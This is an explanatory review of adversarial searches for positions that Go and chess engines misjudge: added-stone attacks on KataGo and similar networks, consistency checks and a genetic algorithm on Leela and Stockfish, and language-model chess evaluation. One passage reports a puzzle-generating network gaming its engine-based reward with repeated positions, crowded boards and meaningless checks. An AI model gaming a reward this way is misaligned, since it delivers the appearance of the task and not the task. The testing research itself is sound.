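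In one of the hard puzzles, only a move at K1 wins, but KataGo never settled on it, even after more than 200,000 visits. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reports that KataGo's estimated win rate stayed at around 30–34%, although the correct figure is 100%. A KataGo examiner would have judged White to be losing, and the hint would not have helped, because the estimate for K1 stayed below 40%. Rotating the board would not reveal the error if every orientation scored about a third.

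The error is large in win rate but may be tiny in points. The puzzles are decided by half a point, and several moves have almost the same value, so a small counting mistake can reverse the predicted winner. The puzzles are also deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often KataGo is wrong in ordinary games. For future work, Husna and Müller suggest testing its estimates more directly by comparing the win rates it gives to moves the solver has proved winning, which should be close to 1, with those for losing moves, which should be close to 0.

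## Searching for misjudged positions in Go

KataGo misjudges so few positions that a tester may have to try thousands of changed boards to find a mistake. The target evaluates each board with one pass through its network, but checking its answer takes far more computation. Lan and colleagues used KataGo with 800 visits as their examiner, so each check took about 800 network evaluations. An average game yielded about 600,000 boards that differed from a recorded position only by meaningless stones, and checking them all would have taken about 480 million evaluations. The researchers therefore designed a search that rules out most stones and most boards without running the full examiner.

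### The search, step by step

For a value attack with two stones, the search works as follows:

1. Start at the last position of a recorded game and work back towards the first.
2. Skip the position if the target's and the examiner's win rates for it differ by more than 0.15.
3. Find the black and white stones that would be meaningless there, with the help of a running list of moves that matter.
4. Add one meaningless stone of each colour and have the target evaluate the changed board.
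5. If the target's estimate is far enough from the examiner's estimate for the original board, run the examiner on the changed board. Otherwise, try the next pair of stones.
6. Stop at the first changed board that meets the full criterion.

Lan and colleagues tried pairs of stones only if no single stone worked, so their two-stone success rates appear to include games where one stone was enough.

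The search runs backwards through the game to save time in step 3. Testing about 150 legal moves in each of about 300 positions with the full examiner would take 36 million evaluations per game. A move that matters late in a game usually mattered earlier too. If a black stone on some point would still gain something for Black after move 200, that point was normally open after move 199 as well, and a stone there was worth at least as much. So once a move is on the list, the search can rule it out in earlier positions without another full check.

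The paper proves this under three assumptions. The order of the moves must not affect the position, an extra stone must never hurt its owner, and the move actually played must be the best one both with and without the extra stone. Let W be Black's win rate, s₁₉₉ and s₂₀₀ the positions after moves 199 and 200, and "+ stone" the same position with the extra black stone. Playing the best move doesn't change the win rate, so

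W(s₁₉₉) = W(s₂₀₀) and W(s₁₉₉ + stone) = W(s₂₀₀ + stone).

If the stone raises W after move 200, it must raise W by the same amount after move 199.

Real players make mistakes, so the third assumption often fails. The pseudocode allows for this by computing a quick estimate for every move and running the full examiner only when that estimate conflicts with the list. This procedure can remove a move from the list. A wrong entry does little harm because it only makes the search miss some boards.

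The opposite mistake, where the quick estimate wrongly suggests that a new move is harmless, is more serious because the search accepts the move without a full check. The examiner still has to confirm that the final board is worth about the same as the original, but the effects of two stones that both matter could cancel out. For example, a black stone that raises Black's win rate by 0.2 and a white stone that lowers it by 0.2 would pass this check together.

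### Deciding when to run the examiner

Step 5 saves the most work. As before, v is the target's win rate, V is the examiner's, s is the original board, s′ is the changed one and m is the error margin. A successful attack needs |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ m and |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1. Both conditions contain V(s′), the expensive number. By the triangle inequality,

|v(s′) − V(s′)| ≤ |v(s′) − V(s)| + |V(s) − V(s′)|.

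In a successful attack the left side is at least m and the last term is at most 0.1, so

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ m − 0.1.

This condition no longer contains V(s′). The examiner already computed V(s) in step 2 and can reuse it for every change to the same board.

With a margin of 0.7, the gap has to be at least 0.6. Suppose the examiner gives the original board 0.92 and the target gives a changed board 0.40. The gap is 0.52, so the search skips the changed board. This cannot miss a success, because the stones count as harmless only if the examiner gives the changed board between 0.82 and 1, and every value in that range is less than 0.7 from 0.40.

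If the target gives another board 0.15, the gap is 0.77 and the search runs the examiner. If the examiner gives the changed board 0.90, the target is wrong by 0.75 and the attack succeeds. If the examiner gives it 0.83, the attack fails because the difference of 0.68 is too small.

Lan and colleagues report that this filter removed more than 99% of the changed boards. They calculate the speed-up over a search that runs the examiner on every board as

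(target calls × 800) / (target calls + examiner calls × 800).

Value attacks on KataGo with a margin of 0.5 took an average of 6,152 target calls and 68 examiner calls per game. The formula therefore gives a speedup of 4,921,600 / 60,552, or about 81, and the paper reports 80. Even with the filter, the examiner accounts for about 90% of the work. The speedup applies only to checking changed boards, since the formula assumes both searches start with the same meaningless stones.

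### How often the estimate failed

The targets were the networks of four Go programs, used without look-ahead. KataGo was by far the strongest, followed by Leela Zero (not the chess program Leela). ELF OpenGo (an open reimplementation of AlphaZero) and CGI were weaker than these two and about equal to each other.

The 99 games in the main test came from five collections. One held 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself in training. The other four had 20 games each: AlphaGo Zero against an earlier version called AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Master against human champions, and the finals of two professional tournaments, the LG Cup and the faster Asian TV Cup. The researchers also tested amateur games from an online server.

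The table gives the share of games in which the value attack succeeded, and the average number of boards the target evaluated per game.

| Target network | Margin 0.5: one stone / two stones | Boards tried | Margin 0.7: one stone / two stones | Boards tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99% / 100% | 6,152 | 86% / 94% | 44,638 |
| Leela Zero | 90% / 98% | 37,533 | 70% / 84% | 96,134 |
| ELF OpenGo | 92% / 100% | 11,108 | 65% / 87% | 42,503 |
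| CGI | 100% / 100% | 40 | 100% / 100% | 45 |

Some errors were close to the largest possible. In one amateur game, adding a single stone changed the target's win rate by more than 0.9. In a separate test of KataGo with a margin of 0.9, the two-stone value attack still succeeded in 62% of games.

These percentages are the share of games in which the search found a failure, not the share of changed boards that KataGo misjudged. At a margin of 0.7, the search tried an average of 44,638 boards per game and found a failure in 94% of games, or roughly one failure per 47,500 boards. At a margin of 0.5, it found one per 6,152 boards.

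Even those figures don't give the overall share of boards that KataGo misjudges. The search starts at the end of the game and stops at its first success, so it doesn't sample boards evenly. The averages also include games that were searched in full without success, so successful searches were usually shorter than average.

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so an error can reach the 0.7 margin only if the examiner gives the changed board a win rate of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. The experiment therefore tests whether the network identifies the winning side when the examiner rates one side as clearly ahead. It provides little evidence about smaller errors in balanced positions, which could also mislead someone analysing a game.

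### Strength and robustness

Stronger programs did not have more reliable value functions. Lan and colleagues rank Leela Zero as the most resistant to value attacks, followed by ELF OpenGo, KataGo and CGI. KataGo almost always beats Leela Zero, yet at a margin of 0.5 the search needed about six times as many boards to find a position that Leela Zero misjudged as it did for KataGo. ELF OpenGo and CGI were about equally strong, but the search tried 11,108 boards per game against ELF OpenGo and 40 against CGI.

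The relative ranking of KataGo and ELF OpenGo is less certain because their failure rates are nearly the same. At a margin of 0.7, the search found one failure per 47,500 boards for KataGo and one per 48,900 for ELF OpenGo. Using KataGo as the examiner is unlikely to explain its low ranking, since shared errors would make KataGo look more robust.

The success rate also depends on the type of game. Across all four programs, two-stone value attacks with a margin of 0.7 succeeded in 94% of the amateur games and 95% of the professional tournament games, but in only 81% of AlphaGo Master's games against human champions. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of those games, and Lan and colleagues suggested that such one-sided games are easier to judge because the winner is obvious.

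Researchers generated games between a strong KataGo network with 800 visits and a weaker one with 5 to 1,600 visits, playing 20 games at each setting. When the weaker player had only 5 visits, the strong network was hard to attack, and one-stone attacks failed to change its choice of move in all 20 games. Attacks succeeded more often as the weaker player received more visits. A fair comparison of two networks therefore has to use the same games, and results from close games will probably overstate how often someone could find a failure in lopsided ones.

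### Attacks on the choice of move

A policy attack adds stones to make the target prefer a losing move. A change of move is not an error in itself, because a position often has several good moves. The criterion therefore compares what each move is worth. Let a be the target's preferred move on the original board and a′ its preferred move on the changed one, and let Q(s, a) be the examiner's win rate for the player who makes move a on board s. The attack succeeds if

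- |Q(s, a) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15, so the original choice was good;
- |Q(s′, a′) − V(s′)| ≥ m, so the new choice is bad;
- |Q(s′, a) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1, so the original choice would still have been good;
- |Q(s, a′) − V(s)| ≥ m, so the new choice would have been bad on the original board too.

Suppose the examiner estimates the player's win rate at 0.90 on both boards. The original move leaves it at 0.88 on either board, but the new move lowers it to 0.15, a drop of 0.75. If the margin m is 0.7, the attack succeeds. The search skips positions where the player's win rate is below m, since no move could lower it by that much.

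The last condition also works as a filter. Before evaluating the changed board, the examiner checks how bad the new move would be on the original board. Many changed boards can lead to the same new move, so the search can reuse the result of this check.

In Lan and colleagues' main example, Black can kill a large group of white stones by playing at E1. After the researchers added stones at B19 and P1, KataGo with 50 visits played at E11 instead. That move saved four black stones but let the white group live.

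The results for the networks without look-ahead were:

| Target network | Margin 0.5: one stone / two stones | Boards tried | Margin 0.7: one stone / two stones | Boards tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 70% / 92% | 128,228 | 55% / 82% | 231,895 |
| Leela Zero | 92% / 97% | 17,218 | 75% / 93% | 36,438 |
| ELF OpenGo | 93% / 97% | 16,387 | 77% / 88% | 31,258 |
| CGI | 87% / 96% | 16,495 | 75% / 89% | 24,915 |

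Here the ranking did follow playing strength. KataGo's policy was by far the hardest to attack, although using KataGo as the examiner may have exaggerated its lead.

The paper concludes that the policy is generally harder to attack than the value. That is clearly true of KataGo and CGI, but the reverse is true of Leela Zero. With a margin of 0.7, two-stone attacks changed Leela Zero's move in 93% of games and succeeded against its value estimate in 84%, and the policy attacks needed fewer than half as many boards as the value attacks.

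A network's policy can evidently be robust while its value function is fragile, even though the two outputs share most of their parameters. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) studied disagreements between these outputs in AlphaZero. He found failures in both that look-ahead hides, and modified the training method to make the two outputs agree more closely.

### Dependence on the last move

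Many policy attacks worked because the networks relied too heavily on the last move, and the added stones had taken its place in the record. Lan and colleagues therefore tried a simple remedy. The program evaluates the same board twice, the second time with the recorded moves rearranged so that two earlier moves come last, and averages the two policies:

p_r(a|s) = (p(a|s) + p(a|s̄)) / 2.

Here p(a|s) is the probability the policy assigns to move a, and s̄ is the board with the rearranged record. Suppose the network assigns 0.02 to the winning move and 0.60 to a losing move with the original record, but 0.85 and 0.05 with the rearranged one. The averages are 0.435 for the winning move and 0.325 for the losing one, so the program now chooses the winning move. The method works only if the rearranged moves form a legal sequence.

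The researchers ran the policy attack against this averaged version of KataGo on AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, with a margin of 0.5. The success rate fell from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89% with two. The attack succeeded more often against KataGo with 25 visits, at 79% and 100%, although 25 visits need far more computation than the averaged version's two network evaluations. But the collection has only 19 games. The number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 11 with one stone and from 19 to 17 with two, so the evidence that averaging helps against two stones is weak.

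Lan and colleagues report the remedy only for policy attacks, so it's unclear how many of the value failures came from the stones themselves and how many from the altered record.

KataGo's users can now reduce this dependence when they analyse a game. A May 2024 copy of KataGo's example configuration file includes an analysis setting that is meant to stop bad or invented move sequences from affecting its move predictions. The description covers only the policy, so the setting may not protect the value estimate.

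### Removing the territory restriction, and testing another game

In the main experiments, the added stones had to be in settled territory. Lan and colleagues also attacked KataGo's network without this restriction on four of the collections, using a margin of 0.7. The success rate of the two-stone value attack stayed the same in each collection, between 95% and 100%. The success rate of the two-stone policy attack, which had ranged from 80% to 100% depending on the collection, rose to 100% in all four.

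Stones in settled territory were therefore enough to cause nearly all the value failures that the search could find. Stones elsewhere made it easier to change the move, but people find it harder to confirm that such stones are meaningless, so the additional policy failures depend more heavily on the examiner being right.

Dropping the restriction also let the researchers apply the method to NoGo, where players don't score territory. They used games that the target network had played against itself on a 9-by-9 board, each of which offered about 10,000 changed boards. The search found wrong moves in half of the games. The examiner used the target's own network with 800 visits, so look-ahead alone was enough to expose these mistakes. The filter made the search 307 times faster than running the examiner on every board.

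### Errors the search cannot find, and later work

Step 2 skips positions that the target already misjudges, so the search finds only errors that appear after the stones are added. Lan and colleagues point out that Go programs also have well-known weaknesses in ordinary positions, such as ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and very long groups called dragons. They attribute these weaknesses to the design of the networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods.

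The search also misses errors that the target and examiner share. An experienced Go player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* wrote that all current neural Go programs make the same large errors in the final positions of games lost to cyclic-group attacks. If this is right, even an examiner from a different project could miss these errors.

A tester can avoid both problems by building a position whose answer is already clear. Wang and colleagues made one in which Black has several separate groups and wins by connecting them all. If White plays between two groups, Black connects those two. Otherwise, Black connects any pair. A person can follow this rule easily, but KataGo lost 40% of its games as Black when playing the position against a copy of itself. The position looks nothing like a normal game, so the result shows a weakness in KataGo but not how often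 that weakness affects normal games.

An exact solver can reveal misjudged positions by proving the correct result. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) includes a problem in which Black has to save a group by letting White capture some stones and then capturing White's stones in return. The solver proved that Black can live. On a scale from −1 to 1, an AlphaZero-style network gave one position from the problem 0.99 for White and the next position −0.61 for Black, so both estimates favoured the wrong player. The study suggests that such patterns may be too rare in the training data.

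No published study appears to have repeated the two-stone search on KataGo's newer networks, so the percentages from 2022 may not apply to them. Husna and Müller tested a newer network, but on endgame puzzles with known solutions. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes attacks on KataGo's strongest network of December 2023, but those came from trained opponents that played whole games.

Researchers also add stones to KataGo's positions for other purposes. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* placed stones at random in positions from 200 self-play games to measure how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other. Using 100 random placements per position instead of 1 changed the measure by only a few percent of its peak. A random stone can change who is actually winning, so a large shift in KataGo's estimate in this test is not evidence of an error.

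## Searching for misjudged positions in chess

Chess has no equivalent of Go's meaningless stones, because an extra piece nearly always matters. Fluri and colleagues instead searched for positions where the engine failed their consistency checks, which need no examiner. Their search can also move between positions with different true values, because it compares each position only with its own counterpart.

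### Leela's failure rates

The researchers tested Leela 0.29 in 2023, with 400 visits per position. Three of their four checks used 400,000 positions from Caissabase, a database of master games. They chose middle-game positions because players have already studied openings and endgames heavily. Each position came after move 15 and had at least ten pieces on the board, more than five of them queens, rooks, bishops or knights.

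To test rotations and reflections, the researchers used 200,000 random boards without pawns. Leela evaluated each position in all eight orientations, and they recorded the largest difference between its evaluations.

The table gives the share of positions where the gap in q was above each limit.

| Check | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect (random boards) | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
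| Play the recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Exchange colours | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Large gaps were rare. Gaps above 0.5 occurred on about 180 random boards and, in the master-game positions, after about 120 recommended moves, about 40 forced moves and fewer than 40 colour exchanges. For each of these gaps, at least one of the two estimates was off by more than 0.25. When a gap is above 1.0, the two estimates must favour different players, because q runs from −1 to 1.

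These rates don't fairly rank how well Leela handles each check. Rotation and reflection had more chances to produce a large gap, because the researchers took the largest difference among eight boards instead of comparing two. Some of the small gaps after recommended moves are also normal changes in a forecast from one move to the next.

The low rates for exchanging colours probably come from how the board is encoded. AlphaZero's network always receives the board from the perspective of the player to move, and Leela's follows the same design. A position and its colour-exchanged version therefore give the network almost identical inputs, so it can pass this check without having learned the symmetry.

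### Random boards and real games

Leela learned from games that normally begin with 16 pawns, so its errors on random pawnless boards may reveal little about how well it judges the positions people analyse.

The master-game results partly answer this objection, because large gaps also occurred in real middle-game positions, including the one where Leela recommended a rook move that allowed checkmate. But gaps above 0.5 were three times as frequent on the random boards as after recommended moves in master games, and nine times as frequent as after forced moves. Someone who used Leela with 400 visits to analyse 100 games, with 40 middle-game positions each, would find about one gap above 0.5 between a position and the one after the recommended move.

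A critic might also doubt that Leela is superhuman with only 400 visits. Fluri and colleagues chose this number as a compromise between speed and strength, and they cite Marco Meloni's tests of Leela and Stockfish at different search lengths to support it. When they repeated the recommended-move check with up to 3,200 visits, they still found failures, but fewer.

### The genetic algorithm

Random sampling spends most of its time on boards that have no large gap. For a more efficient search, Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each round and varies them to make the next. It needs only the program's estimates, not access to its network. The researchers limited it to comparing each board with its 180-degree rotation, and gave Leela 1,600 visits per position. The algorithm works as follows:

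1. **Start.** Generate 1,000 random boards without pawns, with the same four pieces on each side.
2. **Fitness.** Score each board b by the gap |q(b) − q(R(b))|, where R(b) is the board after a 180-degree rotation.
3. **Selection.** Draw a random group of boards, keep the one with the largest gap, and repeat. The researchers used 10% of the population, which most likely means groups of 100.
4. **Exchange of pieces.** Pair the selected boards at random and swap pieces between them. For example, if both players have a knight on the first board and a bishop on the second, the algorithm can exchange the knights for the bishops. Each board still has equal forces.
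5. **Mutation.** Make one random change to each board. The algorithm can move a piece to an adjacent or a distant empty square, play a legal move that captures nothing, change whose turn it is, replace one type of piece for both players, or rotate or flip the board.
6. **Repeat.** Return to step 2 for up to 20 generations, then start again with new random boards. Stop after 50,000 positions in total.

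Suppose rotating a board changes q by 0.10, and a mutation that moves one rook to the next square increases this difference to 0.35. The new board is more likely to survive selection, so later mutations build on it. Moving the rook may well have changed who is winning, but this doesn't matter because the algorithm compares the new board only with its own rotation.

The researchers ran the algorithm three times and compared it with a random search of the same size. The table gives the share of positions with a gap above each threshold.

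| Search | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Genetic, first run | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Genetic, second run | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | <0.01% |
| Genetic, third run | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0% |

The genetic algorithm found fewer small gaps than random search but more large ones. Out of 50,000 boards, random search found about 25 with a gap above 0.5, while the three genetic runs found about 100, 250 and 150. The second run also found a gap above 1.0, which random search never did.

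Fluri and colleagues report that the algorithm found up to nine times as many failures as random search, which matches the first run's results for gaps above 0.75. The second run found about 20 times as many, but random search found only about five such boards, so neither ratio is precise. The algorithm's results were stable across runs for small gaps, but the number of failures with gaps above 0.5 varied by a factor of 2.5, although the researchers describe the algorithm as stable.

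The paper does not make clear whether the random search also used only the 180-degree rotation. If it took the largest difference among all eight orientations, as in the main experiment, it had more chances to find a gap on each board. This would help explain why it found more small gaps, and the comparison would then understate the genetic algorithm's advantage on large ones.

Many of the 100 to 250 failures may also be small variations on the same error, because boards in later generations descend from a few successful ancestors. A full cycle of 20 generations uses 20,000 positions, so a run of 50,000 covers only two and a half cycles. Similar failures are useful for studying one error closely, but the percentages do not measure how often Leela is wrong on pawnless boards in general.

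### Stockfish with two kinds of evaluation

To find out whether other designs had similar failures, Fluri and colleagues ran the four checks on Stockfish 15.1. This version could evaluate positions with either its neural network or a handcrafted formula based on features that human experts had chosen.

The researchers set the length of each search so that both versions of Stockfish were about as strong as Leela with 400 visits, which they confirmed in matches of at least 1,000 games. The neural version needed about 81,000 positions per search. The handcrafted version needed about 4.1 million, although the paper gives 1.4 million in one place. The researchers then used Stockfish's own formula to convert its centipawn scores to win, draw and loss probabilities, and converted those to q.

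In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of gaps above 0.05 and the second is the share above 0.5.

| Check | Neural, 81,000 positions | Handcrafted, 4.1 million | Handcrafted, 81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the recommended move | 25.6% / 1.1% | 17.0% / 0.2% | 23.2% / 1.2% |
| Exchange colours | 25.0% / 0.9% | 16.4% / 0.2% | 25.8% / 1.0% |
| Play the only legal move | 11.1% / 0.8% | 15.6% / 0.4% | 25.0% / 1.9% |
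| Rotate or reflect | 7.5% / 1.8% | 3.7% / 0.4% | 25.9% / 6.9% |

Stockfish had far more gaps above 0.5 than Leela, but their numbers are not directly comparable. Leela gives a score of exactly 1 or −1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, while Stockfish does so whenever it calculates a high enough probability of a win or loss. If both engines rate one version of a position as a draw and the other as almost certainly winning, Leela might give 0 and 0.9 and Stockfish 0 and 1. The same mistake then produces a larger gap in Stockfish. Fluri and colleagues also took the many extreme gaps as evidence that Stockfish's formula for win probabilities was poorly calibrated, meaning that its percentages did not match the real chances.

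The difference in scale probably doesn't fully explain the results. When the researchers exchanged colours, Stockfish's neural version had a gap above 0.05 in 25.0% of positions, compared with 0.4% for Leela. Some of Stockfish's gaps may come from the effect of move order on its search rather than from its network.

The handcrafted version had fewer gaps above 0.5 than the neural version on all four checks, even though its formula is the weaker evaluator. It also searched about 50 times as many positions. To separate the two effects, Fluri and colleagues ran it again with 81,000 positions. Its failure rates rose to about the neural version's level for recommended moves and exchanged colours, and well above it for the other two checks. They called this slight evidence that the longer search, not the formula, had made the handcrafted version more consistent.

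These searches are also very short for Stockfish, which even at its 2017 speed would examine 81,000 positions in about a thousandth of a second. The failure rates therefore apply to Stockfish limited to the level of Leela with 400 visits, not to Stockfish as people normally use it.

### Metamorphic tests of Stockfish

Software engineers have also run metamorphic tests on Stockfish, and Hu and colleagues summarise two studies. In the first, Méndez and colleagues used more than 40,000 positions and several relations, including symmetrical versions of a position and exchanged colours, and found unexpected differences for every relation.

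In the second study, Martin and colleagues reproduced these differences under the original conditions, including a search depth of only ten half-moves. They then tried deeper searches, positions from real games and other versions of Stockfish, and found the engine much more consistent. The high failure rates in the first study therefore depended heavily on the test setup.

This is also relevant to the Stockfish results of Fluri and colleagues. Some of the failures occurred in positions from master games, so unnatural boards cannot explain all of them, but a short search could still explain many.

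No well-known study has repeated their full set of checks on current versions of Leela or Stockfish. Stockfish has changed considerably since 2023. It dropped the handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1, and version 19 uses a network trained on different data, so the percentages for version 15.1 may be out of date.

### Rewarding positions that mislead a weak engine

A search for misjudged positions can also reward something other than inconsistency. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to create chess positions with surprising solutions. A companion paper, *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025), describes part of the reward as a check that a strong engine could solve the position but a weak one could not. The researchers wanted entertaining puzzles, not engine errors, but such a reward favours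 positions where a short search is misleading.

They began by training a network on about 4.4 million puzzles from the chess website Lichess. The network learned to write a position as text, one symbol at a time. It then generated new positions, and Stockfish analysed them. Each position received a reward of

- 1 if it passed tests for uniqueness and counter-intuitiveness;
- 0 if it was legal but failed either test;
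- −2 if it was illegal.

A position passed the uniqueness test if the best move's chance of winning exceeded the second-best move's by at least 0.5. For example, a position with chances of 0.9 and 0.3 passes because the difference is 0.6.

The counter-intuitiveness score depended mainly on how deep Stockfish had to search before it first found the move it recommended after its longest search. The score was slightly lower if the move captured a piece, since captures are less surprising. Training then made the network more likely to produce positions like those that had earned a reward.

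| Source of positions | Share that passed both tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Lichess games | 0.03% |
| Lichess puzzles | 2.1% |
| Network trained on the puzzles | 0.22% |
| The same kind of network after training with rewards | 2.5% |

Training with rewards raised the share of qualifying positions more than tenfold, to slightly above the share among the puzzles the network was trained on. But the network also earned rewards without making good puzzles. In early experiments it repeated a single successful position or crowded the board with extra pieces. It also exploited weaknesses in the engine, for example by creating positions where the defender had meaningless checks that made them harder for the engine to solve.

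Feng and colleagues reduced these problems by penalising the network for moving too far from its original behaviour, giving no reward for boards with too many pieces of one type, and rejecting positions too similar to earlier ones. The pointless checks can mislead this kind of search, because a string of checks can delay the engine's discovery of the right move even if its value function misjudges nothing in the position.

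The reward also measured how deep Stockfish had to search to find the right move, not how wrong its estimate was. The researchers had considered a measure closer to a value error, the difference between the best move's estimated chance of winning after a shallow search and after a deep one. They tested each measure on small sets of positions they had labelled as counter-intuitive or not. A score of 1 meant that a measure ranked every counter-intuitive position ahead of the others. On the 41 test positions, the depth at which Stockfish found the move scored 0.74 and the difference in estimates only 0.32, so the researchers left the difference out of the final reward. Someone looking for errors in a value function would have more reason to include it.

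Even then, the method would use the deeper search as the reference, so it would miss errors that both searches share. A consistency check could expose some of these errors.

Generated positions can also be unrealistic. Eight experienced players rated the realism of puzzles from 0 to 3. Their average rating was 2.28 for automatically selected puzzles from the network, 2.53 for Lichess puzzles and 2.74 for puzzles from books. The ratings varied enough that these differences are uncertain. However, the three experts who reviewed a hand-picked collection for Veeriah and colleagues also found some positions unrealistic.

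Feng and colleagues describe another method that gives more control over realism. It starts from a real position, adds or removes pieces or plays random moves, and keeps the versions that score best. The positions still resemble real games after a few rounds of small changes, but become stranger with more rounds and larger changes. A tester could use this method with a consistency check as the reward, and so start from real positions instead of the random pawnless boards the genetic algorithm started from.

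### Language models as chess evaluators

Language models were not built to play chess. They receive a position as text and, unlike Leela and Stockfish, have no dedicated value function or tree search. In late 2025, Hu and colleagues asked six language models for centipawn scores and compared their answers for equivalent positions. They counted a pair as consistent if the two scores were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. They measured accuracy against Stockfish 16.1.

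All six models failed when the researchers rotated pawnless boards by 180 degrees. The share of consistent pairs ranged from 1.6% for DeepSeek Chat to 10.6% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The models did better when the researchers swapped the colours, mirrored the board left to right, or described the position in words instead of standard notation. The second column of the table combines these three tests and counts only pairs where the model gave two ordinary scores rather than claiming a forced checkmate.

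| Model | Inconsistent pairs, without rotation | Average difference from Stockfish (centipawns) | Illegal positions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 330 | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 14.2% | 443 | 44.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 16.5% | 394 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17.2% | 362 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.6% | 595 | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40.9% | 736 | 55.6% |

The two least accurate models were also the least consistent. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at rejecting illegal positions, despite its poor accuracy and consistency.

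Many of the rotation failures occurred before the models evaluated the position. The models refused to score a rotated position 1,367 times, compared with 355 times for the same positions before rotation. Of the refusals after rotation, 1,324 described a legal position as illegal or impossible, and 818 included a claim that one side had more than one king. Hu and colleagues suggest the models had learned the usual appearance of chess notation, in which Black's pieces tend to come first and White's last, but they could not test this explanation without access to the models' internal workings. The positions were also unusual before rotation, because the researchers had made them by playing random moves and removing all the pawns.

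Average gaps were a misleading measure of these failures. GPT-5.1 had the largest average gap after rotation, at 2,531 centipawns, while DeepSeek Chat had 997. But GPT-5.1's average covered 366 of the 500 pairs, and DeepSeek Chat's covered only the 32 where it gave two ordinary scores. In most of the others, DeepSeek Chat claimed a forced checkmate in at least one position. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the outcome of every pair, including refusals and claims of checkmate, alongside any average.

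Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model that reasoned before answering, but it still raised false alarms. On positions with a single legal move, it claimed a forced checkmate in 297 of its 437 numerical answers, although Stockfish had found none at a depth of 12 half-moves. A deeper search later found checkmates in some of the positions, so some of these claims may be correct. The researchers also did not run the same model with and without reasoning, so the study cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

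## Checking whether look-ahead corrects the error

Many of the errors described so far came from a network without look-ahead or from a short search. People who analyse games usually let the program search for longer, so a tester also has to check whether an error disappears with more search. Look-ahead corrects an estimate only if the search examines the moves that expose the error and the network correctly judges the positions after those moves.

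### Moves the search never tries

AlphaZero-type programs decide what to examine next with a formula called PUCT (predictor plus upper confidence bounds applied to trees). At each position s on the way down the tree, the program picks the move a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value found so far after move a from position s, judged for the player making the move, and P(s, a) is the policy's probability for that move. N(s, a) is the number of visits to the move, N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and the constant c sets how strongly the program favours moves it has rarely tried.

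Suppose two moves have the same estimated value, but the policy gives one of them a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.001. The values cancel, and so do c and √N(s). If the first move has had n visits and the second none, the program tries the second when

0.001 > 0.9 / (1 + n),

which first happens after about 900 visits. A search of 50 visits never gets there. Even when the favourite has had all 50, an untried move of equal value needs a policy probability of more than 0.9/51, or about 1.8%.

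The example assumes that both estimates stay equal, that the untried move starts with the same value as the favourite, and that the program adds no random noise to its policy. It also ignores the other legal moves, whose visits would only add to the delay.

The starting value of an untried move strongly affects how soon the search tries it. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of AlphaZero in which untried moves start at Q = 0, the score of an even position, and c is 2. If the favourite scores a steady 0.4, the second move has to make up that difference through the rest of the formula, which takes about 42,000 visits. If the favourite scores −0.4, the program tries the second move after only 18 visits. This kind of search therefore widens much sooner in positions that look bad than in positions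 that look good. Other programs use different starting values, so the exact numbers don't apply to them.

A low policy probability for the right move does the most harm when the value function is also wrong. If the policy favours a losing move but the network evaluates the positions after it as lost, the move's average value falls and the search soon turns to other moves. If the network overrates those positions as well, the average stays high and the search keeps choosing the losing move.

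### Errors that continue down the line

Averaging reduces scattered errors but not shared ones. Suppose part of the error in each evaluation, b, is the same in every position, while the rest varies independently from one position to the next and has a typical size of σ. After N visits, the error in the average is then roughly

b ± σ/√N.

With a shared error of b = 0.6 and a varying error of standard deviation σ = 0.3, a search of 900 visits shrinks the varying part to 0.01 and leaves the shared part at 0.6. This also assumes that the varying errors are independent, which is generous because positions a few moves apart share most of their stones or pieces.

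A search can escape a shared error by reaching positions where the error stops, such as a finished game or the moment after a disputed group is captured. Suppose a player is winning, but the network scores every position at −0.6 until a capture many moves later, and at 0.8 after it. If a share p of the visits gets past the capture, the average is

0.8p − 0.6(1 − p) = 1.4p − 0.6,

which is positive only if p is above 43%. The search has little reason to send 43% of its visits there, because every position on the way looks bad for the player who has to choose the moves. This may help explain why some trained opponents still beat KataGo when it uses millions of visits.

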